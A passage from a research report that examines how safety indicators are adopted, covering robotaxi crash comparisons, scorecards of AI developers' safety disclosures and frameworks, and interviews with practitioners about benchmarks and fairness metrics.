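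Waymo has since repeated the comparison with far more driving. The latest peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises the main results as 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections. Waymo reported 271.3 million miles on its website by June 2026, so the peer-reviewed study covers about a fifth of the distance behind its current claims.

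The human benchmark, which Waymo constructs, deserves as much attention as Waymo's own crashes. According to EVwire's *Waymo safety update*, the company claimed 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 220 million miles to March 2026, a reduction of 82%. Those figures imply about 155 injury crashes for Waymo and 862 for human drivers, a human rate of 3.9 per million miles. The human rate in the earlier study was 2.80. Waymo now drives in more cities and on a different mix of streets, which could account for the increase. Against the old benchmark, the reduction would be about 75%, which is still large but seven points below the headline figure.

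The same update claims 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries, or about three for Waymo against 48 for human drivers. One or two more such crashes would change the percentage noticeably, but Waymo's rate would still be well below the benchmark.

Independent researchers have reached similar results. A July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, according to Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Differences in which crashes are reported to police may explain part of that gap. Because the figures for human drivers come from police records, such differences would also make the comparison less reliable elsewhere.

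Streetsblog USA objects that human drivers are too low a bar. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a company could beat it and still have more crashes than a sober, attentive driver. But the average is a sensible comparison for a city deciding whether robotaxis would reduce injuries, because robotaxis would replace some of the drivers it includes.

### Tesla's safety report

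For years, Tesla has published the average number of miles between crashes for cars using its driver-assistance software, and compared it with cars driven without the software and with a national average. Most of the cars using the software have a driver who must supervise, so Tesla's figure reflects the driver and the software together and can't show how the software would perform alone.

Drivers also tend to use such software on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose the software has no effect on crashes, and cars crash once per 4 million miles on motorways and once per million miles elsewhere. If 90% of assisted miles are on motorways, assisted cars will average about 3.1 million miles between crashes. If only 30% of unassisted miles are on motorways, unassisted cars will average about 1.3 million. The software would then appear to more than double the distance between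 crashes.

The national average also includes older cars with fewer safety features and comes from records that may define a crash differently. A fairer comparison would match the type of road, the age of the car and the severity of the crash. Waymo's studies do more of this by using local benchmarks and separating types of crash, and they also cover cars without drivers. Both companies chose measures that suit them, but Waymo published enough of its method for others to find its weaknesses.

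Both companies had reason to publish favourable numbers without being told to by a regulator, since passengers and buyers care about safety. Compulsory crash reports still strengthened Waymo's evidence, because its claim would be much less convincing if it could choose which crashes to disclose, however careful its statistics.

### What permission to operate secures

A regulator that controls access to the market hardly needs to search for missing reports, because it is waiting for them. In the invented example of a firm deciding whether to adopt a test, a $5 million penalty needed a 4% chance of detection to make adoption worthwhile. If the firm could lose a $50 million market instead, a 0.4% chance would be enough. Refusing to compute a required indicator is therefore too risky for almost any serious developer. This explains why hundreds of Chinese services have filed, while few New York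 employers in the Cornell study had published an audit.

Disclosure is also more reliable, but who sees the results varies. California's old reports let the public compare companies, but the comparisons were misleading. Chinese providers give their scores to the authorities, and outsiders can't use the filing lists to compare models or to see that nearly all of them score just over 90%.

Permission to operate has much less influence on how engineers use a result. A Chinese developer might use its test scores to choose between two versions of a model, or it might run the test only once, a week before filing, on a model it has already decided to launch. The report would be the same in both cases. Similarly, a company could submit disengagement counts every year but rely on other tests to decide when a car was ready.

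Engineers sometimes have good reason to use measures other than crash rates. At the rate in its March 2026 figures, Waymo has about three injury crashes a week, over 4 million miles of driving. If a software update raised that rate by 20%, Waymo would need roughly 17 months of driving to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 95% confidence level. Crash rates are valuable for judging the whole service over several years, but a company that frequently updates its software needs faster measures, such as simulated crashes or close calls, to decide whether a particular version is safe.

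Regulators can ask for evidence of those decisions as well as scores. California's safety case must include examples of safety incidents and how the company dealt with them, and under the Chinese standard, assessors check the training records for safety work. In California the company chooses its own examples, so it can pick incidents it handled well. An official would learn more about whether the numbers affected the company's decisions by choosing a few incidents at random from the crash reports and asking what the company changed after each.

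## Published documents: which safety indicators developers report

Outside China, companies that build frontier models mostly decide for themselves which safety results to publish in their system cards, frameworks and other documents. Several research groups have scored these documents for disclosure, the second level of adoption, and sometimes for written commitments, the third. A company with a low score may have skipped a test, or run it without publishing the result.

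### Which benchmarks appear in model releases

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records whether the developers of seven models released in 2025 had published their results on nine capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and programming, and nine "responsible AI" benchmarks. The responsible AI benchmarks cover bias (BBQ), resistance to harmful requests (HarmBench and StrongREJECT), hacking skill (Cybench), knowledge useful for making weapons (WMDP), factual accuracy (SimpleQA), toxic conversations (Toxic WildChat) and manipulation (MakeMePay and MakeMeSay).

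| Model | Developer | Capability benchmarks reported, of 9 | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | Google | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | Mistral | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | 0 | 0 |

The developers reported 36 of a possible 63 capability results (57%) but only five of 63 responsible-AI results (8%). OpenAI's only responsible-AI result was for StrongREJECT, which no other developer reported. A customer could therefore compare these models on several measures of capability but almost none of safety.

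According to Stanford HAI, the companies test safety internally but seldom publish results that outsiders can compare. Popular leaderboards also focus on reasoning, coding and mathematics, so a developer gets more attention for a good coding score than for a good bias score. Some safety properties are hard to score the same way across applications, since a fairness measure that suits hiring software may not suit a medical tool.

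Developers also report results on outside tests that are not among the nine benchmarks, and these results are not counted in the comparison. In spring 2025, for example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published results on versions of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). Google DeepMind also reported WMDP results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Stanford HAI lists none for Gemini 3. Google may have dropped the benchmark or published the result in a document that Stanford HAI did not count.

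A developer may not report results for every model it releases, even on a benchmark it designed and made public. OpenAI created MakeMePay, in which one model tries to talk another into handing over money, but Stanford HAI found no published MakeMePay result for GPT-5.2.

Outsiders can run many of these tests without the developer's help. On AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, several frontier models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, and every model did worse when testers used prompts written to defeat its safeguards. The public can therefore learn how a model scores on a test that its developer never mentions, but not whether the developer considered it before releasing the model.

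### The detail behind a reported score

In August 2025, researchers published STREAM, a checklist of what a model report should disclose about benchmarks of chemical and biological risk. The items include the number of questions in a test, human experts' scores on it, and which results would suggest a dangerous capability.

Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out between April and June 2025, before the checklist, so the comparison shows what three relatively open companies disclosed on their own, not how well they complied with STREAM.

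Of the 23 criteria, at least one report fully met each of eight, and at least one partly met each of another eight. No report met the remaining seven. No company printed an example question, fully described how its testers drew out the model's abilities, or explained which results would have changed its conclusion. Each company also fell well short of the three companies' combined result. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its adapted version of ProtocolQA, while Google DeepMind met no more than 5 of 19 for any test.

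Outside groups, including SecureBio, FutureHouse, Gryphon Scientific and the consultancy Deloitte, designed or co-designed every biological or chemical test in the three reports. The Stanford table gives a quite different impression. The developers relied heavily on outside expertise for catastrophic risks, but often through private question sets that nobody else could run. For instance, Anthropic reported a 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge without showing whether the questions required simple facts or detailed planning.

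How a developer runs an outside test can also change what readers learn from it. OpenAI gave o3 and its older model o1 a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question. Both scored 59%, so a reader could easily have concluded that the models had stopped improving at virology. SecureBio later tested them on its recommended version, in which a model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio had not yet published that recommendation when OpenAI released its report.

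Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and came close on the others. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts had taken the harder version of that test. Even so, the comparison with experts would probably worry readers more than the comparison with earlier models.

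At least one practice has since moved toward what STREAM recommends. Reed and colleagues noted that OpenAI set indicative thresholds internally and suggested that it share them more openly. In June 2026, OpenAI's card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 explained numerical thresholds for two of its biological tests. OpenAI may have had other reasons, such as California's new law, so the card is weak evidence that the checklist had an effect.

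### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Safety frameworks contain promises about how companies will treat future models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria to find out how firm those promises are. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

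A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% for partial coverage, 50% for moderate coverage and up to 100% for exemplary coverage. A commitment worded as "we may" scores lower than one worded as "we will". One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others checked the results for consistency. The overall score gives equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

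Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026.

Companies scored especially low on the criteria closest to safety indicators. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for numerical risk thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help would be meaningful. None scored above 10% for numerical targets for safeguards, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of attempts to defeat them may succeed. No company stated the largest risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a company with precise thresholds in an internal document would get no credit for them.

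In the March 2026 revision of the study, a composite framework that combines the best treatment of each criterion by any company scores 51%. The researchers conclude that most companies could improve a great deal by copying each other. The composite scores 75% on governance, where the median is 20%, but only 28% on risk analysis, where the median is 17%. Companies can copy audit committees and risk officers from banks, but they have nobody to copy in quantifying the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic.

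The composite probably overstates what is achievable. Scoring involves judgement, so some scores are too generous, and taking the highest of 12 scores for each criterion tends to select those. Companies outside the frontier also provided the top score on 24 of the 65 criteria, and a company whose models are far from dangerous can promise strict measures without expecting to implement them soon.

### Magic's coding threshold

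Magic, which builds AI for programming, set one of the most precise thresholds in the 12 frameworks. The threshold is a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of problems from competitive programming websites. If a model scores above that at the end of a training run, Magic must put in place a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities and its planned safeguards before it develops the model much further or releases it. If the tests aren't ready by then, Magic has promised to halt development.

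This looks like a clear example of the third level of adoption, because outsiders designed the benchmark, anyone can check the score, and the company wrote down the consequence in advance. But Stelling and colleagues gave Magic only 25% on each of two criteria, describing its thresholds and quantifying them. They objected that Magic had not explained why success at programming contests indicates danger, or linked the score to any account of how harm would occur. Magic also had an alternative trigger based on private benchmarks, which it did not describe.

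Magic's reasoning was that a model weaker than those already available adds little danger. When it wrote the framework, the best public model on its list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 48.8%, so a score above 50% would put Magic at the frontier. The threshold makes some sense as a cheap way for a small company to decide when to start expensive testing, but less as a measure of risk, because a model could improve at biology without improving at programming contests. The number also goes out of date as public models improve, and Magic reserved the right to raise it with its board's approval.

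Magic's 25% is still higher than most companies' scores for numerical thresholds. The two criteria together make up about 4% of the overall score, so full marks on both would have raised Magic from 11% to roughly 14% and left it in tenth place. Stelling and colleagues treat a precise number as incomplete until the company justifies it, so their standard is stricter than a simple count of numerical thresholds.

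### Practices that leave little public evidence

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The government did not specify how to check whether the companies kept the commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore turned the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

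OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%, or 25 and four of the 30 indicators if each counts equally. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, and companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. Apple signed only five months before the cut-off, although the researchers also accepted evidence from before a company signed.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The three indicators for this commitment covered cybersecurity, detection of insider threats and limits on staff access. The average score was 17%. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points, and the other 11 companies scored zero.

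These zeros are poor evidence of weak security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, and that a company may keep quiet about its defences to avoid helping attackers. Some signatories also build few models of their own and have little to protect. The Future of Life Institute, which also grades AI companies, leaves this subject out of its grades because companies disclose so little about it.

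The need for secrecy doesn't fully explain why companies leave out security details, though. Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon their highest score for security measures because its safety framework devotes nearly three pages to security and names the encryption standards it uses. xAI and Naver, a South Korean company, scored zero on the same criterion. A company can evidently publish some useful detail without showing attackers how to get in.

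A broader measure of disclosure has also declined. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they reveal about matters such as training data, computing resources and the effects of their models after release. Its average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI interprets this as a loss of transparency, but an average can also fall because companies are added or the questions get harder. If ten companies average 58 and three newcomers score 10 each, the average drops to 47 even though none of the original ten has changed. The fall to 40 is large enough to be worrying, but it doesn't by itself show that a particular company disclosed less.

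### Grades for nine companies in 2026

The most recent of these scorecards is the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas. Four of these columns are from the summer edition, and the fifth gives the overall grade from the previous winter.

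| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D- | F |
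| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F | F |

The risk assessment grade covers what a company has disclosed about testing its current models, including tests of dangerous capabilities, experiments with human users and access for outside testers. The grade for current harms relies partly on four sets of safety benchmarks, two of them from Stanford, that outsiders can run. A company can therefore get a good grade for current harms without publishing any benchmark results.

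The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud failed on risk assessment but beat Meta on current harms. This fits the Chinese standard, which sets pass marks for what a chatbot says but includes no test for dangerous capabilities. The standard can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek files its chatbots under the same rules and did much worse on current harms.

Companies that received failing grades for risk assessment may still have run tests. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies claim. It sent each company a 35-question survey to fill some of the gaps. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. The other four did not, and three of them received an F overall.

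The institute also found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. In mid-2026, about three years after New York City adopted a formula for measuring bias in hiring software, the institute was still advising Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable so that outsiders could check them.

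### Who chooses the criteria

These scorecards are themselves third-party indicators. Their designers decide what a responsible company should publish and report how far companies fall short. Developers may have good reasons to disagree with the criteria.

The choice of criteria can change the ranking. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues judged only the frameworks, and Meta's contained firmer language and clearer descriptions of possible disasters. Other scorecards also cover safety research and model cards. Neither ranking is wrong, but a reader who saw only one would overestimate its certainty.

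People who score companies tend to score them against their own proposals. All three researchers who applied STREAM had helped to write it. SaferAI based its 65 criteria on a framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the scoring. SaferAI had also helped the Emirati company G42 write its safety framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this connection. G42 may have had good advice, but its high score is not independent evidence that its framework is good.

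Agreement between scorecards is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because comparing them won't reveal any problem they all miss. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators to organise its evidence on safety frameworks, although its own experts assign the grades. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped write STREAM, the White House study and the Transparency Index.

Some indicators in the Safety Index also depend on a company's relations with its critics. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Answering the survey makes a company easier to judge, but a developer could decline to answer it, oppose a ban, and still test its models thoroughly.

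The White House study is less vulnerable to this objection because it measures companies against promises they made, in the original words. It still required judgement about what evidence was enough to show, for instance, that a company "empowers" its safety teams. SaferAI instead publishes a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores, so that a company or a sceptical reader can dispute them one at a time. Both approaches are more convincing than a letter grade that averages several experts' confidential judgements with no fixed weights.

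### Developers' replies and changes in behaviour

Reed and colleagues sent their draft assessments to the three companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them. The Future of Life Institute's survey lets companies supply missing evidence, and more than half responded in 2026. xAI did not reply, for the first time since the first edition. Developers thus consider at least some scorecards worth answering, but this does not show that they use them to decide what to test.

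Stelling and colleagues hope that public scores will push companies to improve, especially where reputation affects hiring and relations with regulators. But xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the study, and both lost marks on some criteria because they had replaced specific commitments with vaguer ones. In the Safety Index, one company's overall grade rose between the winter and summer editions, three stayed the same and four fell. The institute added two indicators and one expert between the editions, so small changes in a grade may not reflect changes in the company.

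Meta was the company that rose, after publishing a more detailed safety framework. The score may have influenced Meta's decision to publish, but the institute notes that Meta and four others published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. A company preparing for the EU's Code of Practice would have had to write much of the same material even if nobody had graded the company.

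Scorecards and laws can also create conflicting incentives. A framework gets a higher score when it specifies exactly what the company will do and at which threshold. But California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and a precise commitment is easier to violate than a vague one. A company's lawyers may therefore remove specific commitments that its safety team added to improve its SaferAI score.

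A higher score for a written framework may not mean better practice, either. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Goodhart's law applies to scorecards as well as to tests. Stelling and colleagues scored the text of such promises, and text is easier to change than a model, so a company could raise its score by adding commitments that its staff never carry out.

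Researchers could test whether scorecards work by tracking a recommendation that has a known starting date and that no law requires. STREAM's request for an example question would be a good choice, since none of the three reports from spring 2025 contained one. If later reports commonly included example questions, that would be stronger evidence of the checklist's influence than more reporting of thresholds, which California law also requires developers to describe.

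## Interviews and surveys: which measures practitioners say they use

Employees can sometimes say why their company chose one test over another and whether anyone looked at the result before a release, which published documents seldom show. Researchers have interviewed staff who build AI products, write safety benchmarks or advise on policy, and have surveyed organisations about the rules that influence them. Most of the measures these people discuss are third-party indicators, such as academic benchmarks and free software for detecting bias, and hardly any are metrics that a regulator set.

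### What a benchmark score can decide

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used AI benchmarks at work or had decided not to. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. The interviews covered benchmarks in general, so many of the answers concern capability rather than safety.

All participants used benchmarks to compare models. One engineer likened a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to compare the health of two people. Participants differed over what a better score justifies. For researchers, a better score was often enough by itself, and one said that an academic paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark.

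Product teams need to know whether a model is good enough for their customers, and a model can beat last month's version without being good enough. One participant gave the example of models that score 70–80% on a legal benchmark. A buyer can't tell from the score whether to rely on them or wait for a model that scores 95%, and would judge them differently if human lawyers scored only 60%. Policy staff similarly wanted to know how dangerous a model is in absolute terms, but people may use it in ways that the benchmark doesn't test.

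Poor scores affected decisions more often than good ones. A poor score could end a project, whereas a good one usually just let the model go on to further checks. This can be reasonable. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate models are unsuitable for customers, and a benchmark gives low scores to 14 of them but also to four of the 80 suitable models. A low-scoring model then has a 78% chance of being unsuitable, which is a good reason to stop, but a high-scoring model still has a 7% chance, which may be too high if a failure could injure someone.

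Participants disagreed about whether benchmarks ever affect a launch. One software developer had never seen anyone launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark. But a research scientist who built safety tests inside a company described late nights when colleagues looked for a different version of the model to release because results were disappointing. If they found one, the score had changed a decision, which is the fourth level of adoption.

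Hardy and colleagues labelled ten passages in the transcripts in which a benchmark result directly determined a decision, 14 in which it influenced a decision and two in which it had no influence. These are counts of passages rather than people, and the decisions could be as minor as whether to keep working on a method. Still, the counts suggest that benchmarks matter more in everyday development than the developer's remark implies.

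### Why companies build their own tests

The same research scientist couldn't use public safety benchmarks because his company defined safety through its own policies. A benchmark might count medical advice as harmful, for example, while the company allows it with a warning. Other participants objected to the quality of public tests. One had read through the questions in MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, and found many of them irrelevant or wrong. A researcher in medical AI reported that multiple-choice results poorly predicted how models performed in a clinic.

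Secrecy was another reason. One engineer's company kept its test data private and made sure that its model suppliers would not store the data or train on it. Not every company replaced public benchmarks with its own. One chief technology officer said his company had no automated tests at all, because the improvements its customers cared about were too subtle for a program to score.

Hardy and colleagues interpret the interviews using a theory that people adopt a new technology when they expect it to be useful, find it easy to use, feel social pressure to use it and have the necessary infrastructure. Public benchmarks generally met the last three conditions, but participants in product and policy doubted that they were useful. This could explain why companies publish scores that their own product teams don't trust. Popular benchmarks are easy to run and customers expect them, but that doesn't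 help a manager decide whether to launch.

Safety staff gave similar accounts more recently. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks, four then working in industry and one in academia, between November 2025 and January 2026. The participants in industry said their companies needed safety evaluations for important decisions but did not use published benchmarks for this. Instead, they relied on red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), records of users' conversations and user feedback.

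These sources can reveal problems that a fixed set of questions would miss. One participant mentioned a recent spread of bad advice about the weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. A benchmark written before the drugs became popular would probably contain no questions about them, but a company could find the problem in its users' conversations within days. However, the company would find it only after releasing the model, and outsiders couldn't check how well it had looked.

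A test that closely fits company policy will also miss any harm the policy omits. If a company doesn't regard emotional dependence on a chatbot as a harm, its internal test won't cover it and the model will pass. The interviews show that staff have sound practical reasons for preferring their own tests, but a company that wanted to avoid an awkward result could give the same reasons.

### Why benchmarks go out of date

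Safety benchmarks lose value as people find new ways to phrase harmful requests and as ideas of what is harmful change. Once a benchmark is public, developers may also train on its questions, even by accident. One participant in Li and colleagues' study thought a question was valid only until he shared it with anyone, so he estimated an expiry date for every dataset he published.

Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning every model scores close to the maximum. Suppose two models score 97.5% and 98.5% on 500 questions. If the errors in the two scores are independent, any gap below about 1.7 points could easily be due to chance, so the benchmark can no longer show which model is safer.

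Only one of the five participants, the one who set expiry dates, regularly updated his benchmark. The others had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to. One of them had intended to maintain his, and he put it on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference. But he never found out whether any company was using it, so he had little reason to continue.

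Li and colleagues suggest that this lack of feedback contributes to the gap between public benchmarks and company practice. The problem could reinforce itself. A researcher who hears nothing from users may stop updating the benchmark, which gradually becomes less relevant to the harms that concern companies. Companies then have less reason to use it, and the researcher hears even less. Over the same period, companies can improve their internal tests by learning from each month's new conversations.

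The evidence for this loop is thin, since only one participant named missing feedback as his reason for not maintaining a benchmark. The academic in the study, who worked on mental health, had trouble getting new data, and knowing that companies used his benchmark would not have lowered the cost of clinical experts' time. The original benchmark had required repeated training sessions and several rounds of labelling, because even these experts disagreed about what counts as harm.

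The interviews also don't show that outdated benchmarks lose users. Li and colleagues themselves note that researchers keep citing benchmarks and reusing their data long after conditions have changed. An old benchmark may therefore stay popular in publications while companies ignore it when making decisions. Some companies would ignore even a well-maintained benchmark because it doesn't match their policies.

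Academic incentives add to the problem. One researcher interviewed by Hardy and colleagues complained that conferences will probably reject a paper that offers a new dataset but no new method, so PhD students gain little from the work. An update to an existing dataset is presumably even harder to publish. Li and colleagues propose that standards bodies, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ask companies which benchmarks they use and pass on the answers. Companies could answer without revealing their scores, which should make them more willing to take part.

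### Toolkits for measuring fairness

Some outside measures have spread despite these obstacles. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, dated 2019 to August 2025, of how practitioners handle fairness, privacy, safety and related concerns. Until about 2022, studies consistently found that few practitioners knew the free toolkits for measuring fairness, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360. Since 2023, more practitioners have reported using the toolkits to audit products and adapting them to their own work. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which gives them some connection to Fairlearn.

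A toolkit makes a metric easy to calculate, but the user still has to know which metric fits the problem. In one of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to justify the model with the ones they picked. This can easily lead to a false conclusion. If a biased model has a 30% chance of passing each of ten independent metrics, it has a 97% chance of passing at least one. Real fairness metrics overlap, so the actual chance would be lower, but a team that can choose its metric after seeing the results will usually find one that makes the model look fair.

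In another study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex. But a model can often still infer sex from other data, such as job history, and without the column the team can't easily check whether the model treats men and women differently.

### Time, staff and fit to the product

The most common complaint in the literature is a lack of organisational support, with more than 120 of the 161 studies mentioning that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other development work. Product teams set the deadlines, which can leave the people testing for bias with time for only a superficial check. Small companies tend to have more difficulty because they are trying to survive and have no specialist staff. Support can help, though, and some practitioners kept up the tedious work of documenting evaluations after their employers made it part of their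 performance targets.

More than 100 of the studies report that guidelines and tools are too general for practitioners' work. A bank needs fairness metrics that match lending law, while a hospital needs to know whether a model misjudges the risk to particular groups of patients. Most fairness toolkits were built for software that sorts people into categories, so they are of little use to a team evaluating long chatbot conversations. Practitioners often respond by adapting third-party measures. For example, product managers and data scientists have rewritten items on fairness checklists to suit their existing procedures.

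Researchers could do more of this adaptation themselves. Only 19 of the 161 studies proposed a tool for a particular application, industry or stage of development. One, Farsight, helps developers identify possible harms while they are still prototyping. Its designers worked with ten industry practitioners to fit it into the way practitioners already build prototypes.

These findings agree with the earlier research on public agencies, in which managers used performance figures more when their organisation supported it. But Deng and colleagues found only two studies that ran controlled experiments and 106 that used interviews. Without experiments, it is hard to tell whether support makes people use metrics, because a company that gives its staff time for fairness tests may have managers who would have acted on the results anyway. A researcher could test this by giving a tailored tool to randomly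 chosen teams and comparing their later decisions with those of teams without it.

Many researchers interview people in similar jobs at similar firms, so 120 studies do not represent 120 separate companies. The practitioners most frustrated by a lack of support may also be overrepresented if they are more likely to volunteer for research on responsible AI.

### Accuracy as a substitute for fairness

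A team can also use neither outside nor internal safety indicators and rely instead on ordinary performance measures. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 practitioners who had worked on projects in 23 countries. Their fields included telecommunications, health care and finance, and most worked in teams of four to 12 people. At least seven used general performance metrics, such as accuracy, to judge whether a model was fair.

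Overall accuracy can hide serious unfairness. Suppose a model assesses 900 men and 100 women, and is right about 95% of the men but only 60% of the women. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%. One participant said that a model trained on COVID-19 data was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%, and the model in this example would meet that standard. Calculating accuracy separately for men and women would reveal the problem without any new data or software, provided the team had recorded each person's sex.

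Some participants measured fairness directly, while others had no fairness metric. A data science manager used Fairlearn to compare outcomes and error rates between groups. Another participant sent a chatbot the same query on behalf of Christian and Muslim users and checked whether the answers matched.

When asked what made fairness difficult, 12 of the 26 described problems with data, such as too few examples from some groups, so a better metric alone would not have been enough for many of these teams. Four mentioned unclear definitions or metrics. Only one named lack of time as a separate challenge, although Boufaied and colleagues also found that teams often put deadlines and performance ahead of fairness.

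The recruitment messages did not mention fairness, so the sample is less likely to consist of people with a special interest in it. But the interviewers explained the concept to participants who were unfamiliar with it, and at least one then gave much fuller answers. The interviews may therefore make practitioners look better informed than they are at work.

### Being influenced by a framework

Stanford HAI reports a survey that asked organisations which regulations and standards influence their responsible AI practices.

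| Influence | Share of organisations, 2025 | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 60% (65% in 2024) | The EU's data protection law |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 36% | An international standard for managing AI within an organisation |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 33% | Voluntary guidance from a US government agency |
| No regulatory influence | 12% (17% in 2024) | |

Outside rules clearly affect most of these organisations, but none of the three named in the table sets a safety threshold for AI models. GDPR sets some numerical limits, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting many data breaches to the authorities, but no maximum rate at which a chatbot may reveal personal information. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and the NIST framework advises organisations to choose metrics suited to their own risks.

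Two companies could therefore both name the NIST framework and do very different things. One might calculate how often its fraud detector wrongly flags customers in each age group and delay a release if the rates differ too much. The other might only appoint a committee and write a policy. The framework has influenced both, but only the first company has a safety indicator, which it designed itself. A "yes" in the survey does not show that a developer computes a result, which is the lowest level of adoption.

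Regulation may still matter, because a law can lead a company to hire people who measure things even when it doesn't specify what to measure. Deng and colleagues found that staff often cite present or expected regulation to persuade managers to pay for responsible AI work, especially in companies with established legal departments. In four studies that asked practitioners to rank their concerns, privacy came first every time, which fits the long history of privacy law.

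It can also produce little more than paperwork. Deng and colleagues describe organisations in finance, hiring and health care, which already had laws on privacy or discrimination. These organisations made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided systematic support or people with the right expertise, and the testing remained improvised. This is close to the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, although a shortage of trained staff could have the same effect in a company that sincerely wanted to comply.

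### How far the answers can be generalised

| Source | Who took part | Measures discussed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy and colleagues | 19 people in the US | Public and internal benchmarks | Few participants had rejected benchmarks |
| Li and colleagues | Five benchmark developers | Published safety benchmarks and internal tests | Very small sample, mainly from the researchers' own contacts and social media |
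| Deng and colleagues | Practitioners in 161 studies | Toolkits, checklists and company policies | Little on generative AI or frontier developers |
| Boufaied and colleagues | 26 practitioners, mostly in small teams | Fairness and performance metrics | Volunteers, mostly from LinkedIn |
| Stanford HAI | Organisations | Laws and standards | Records influence rather than use |

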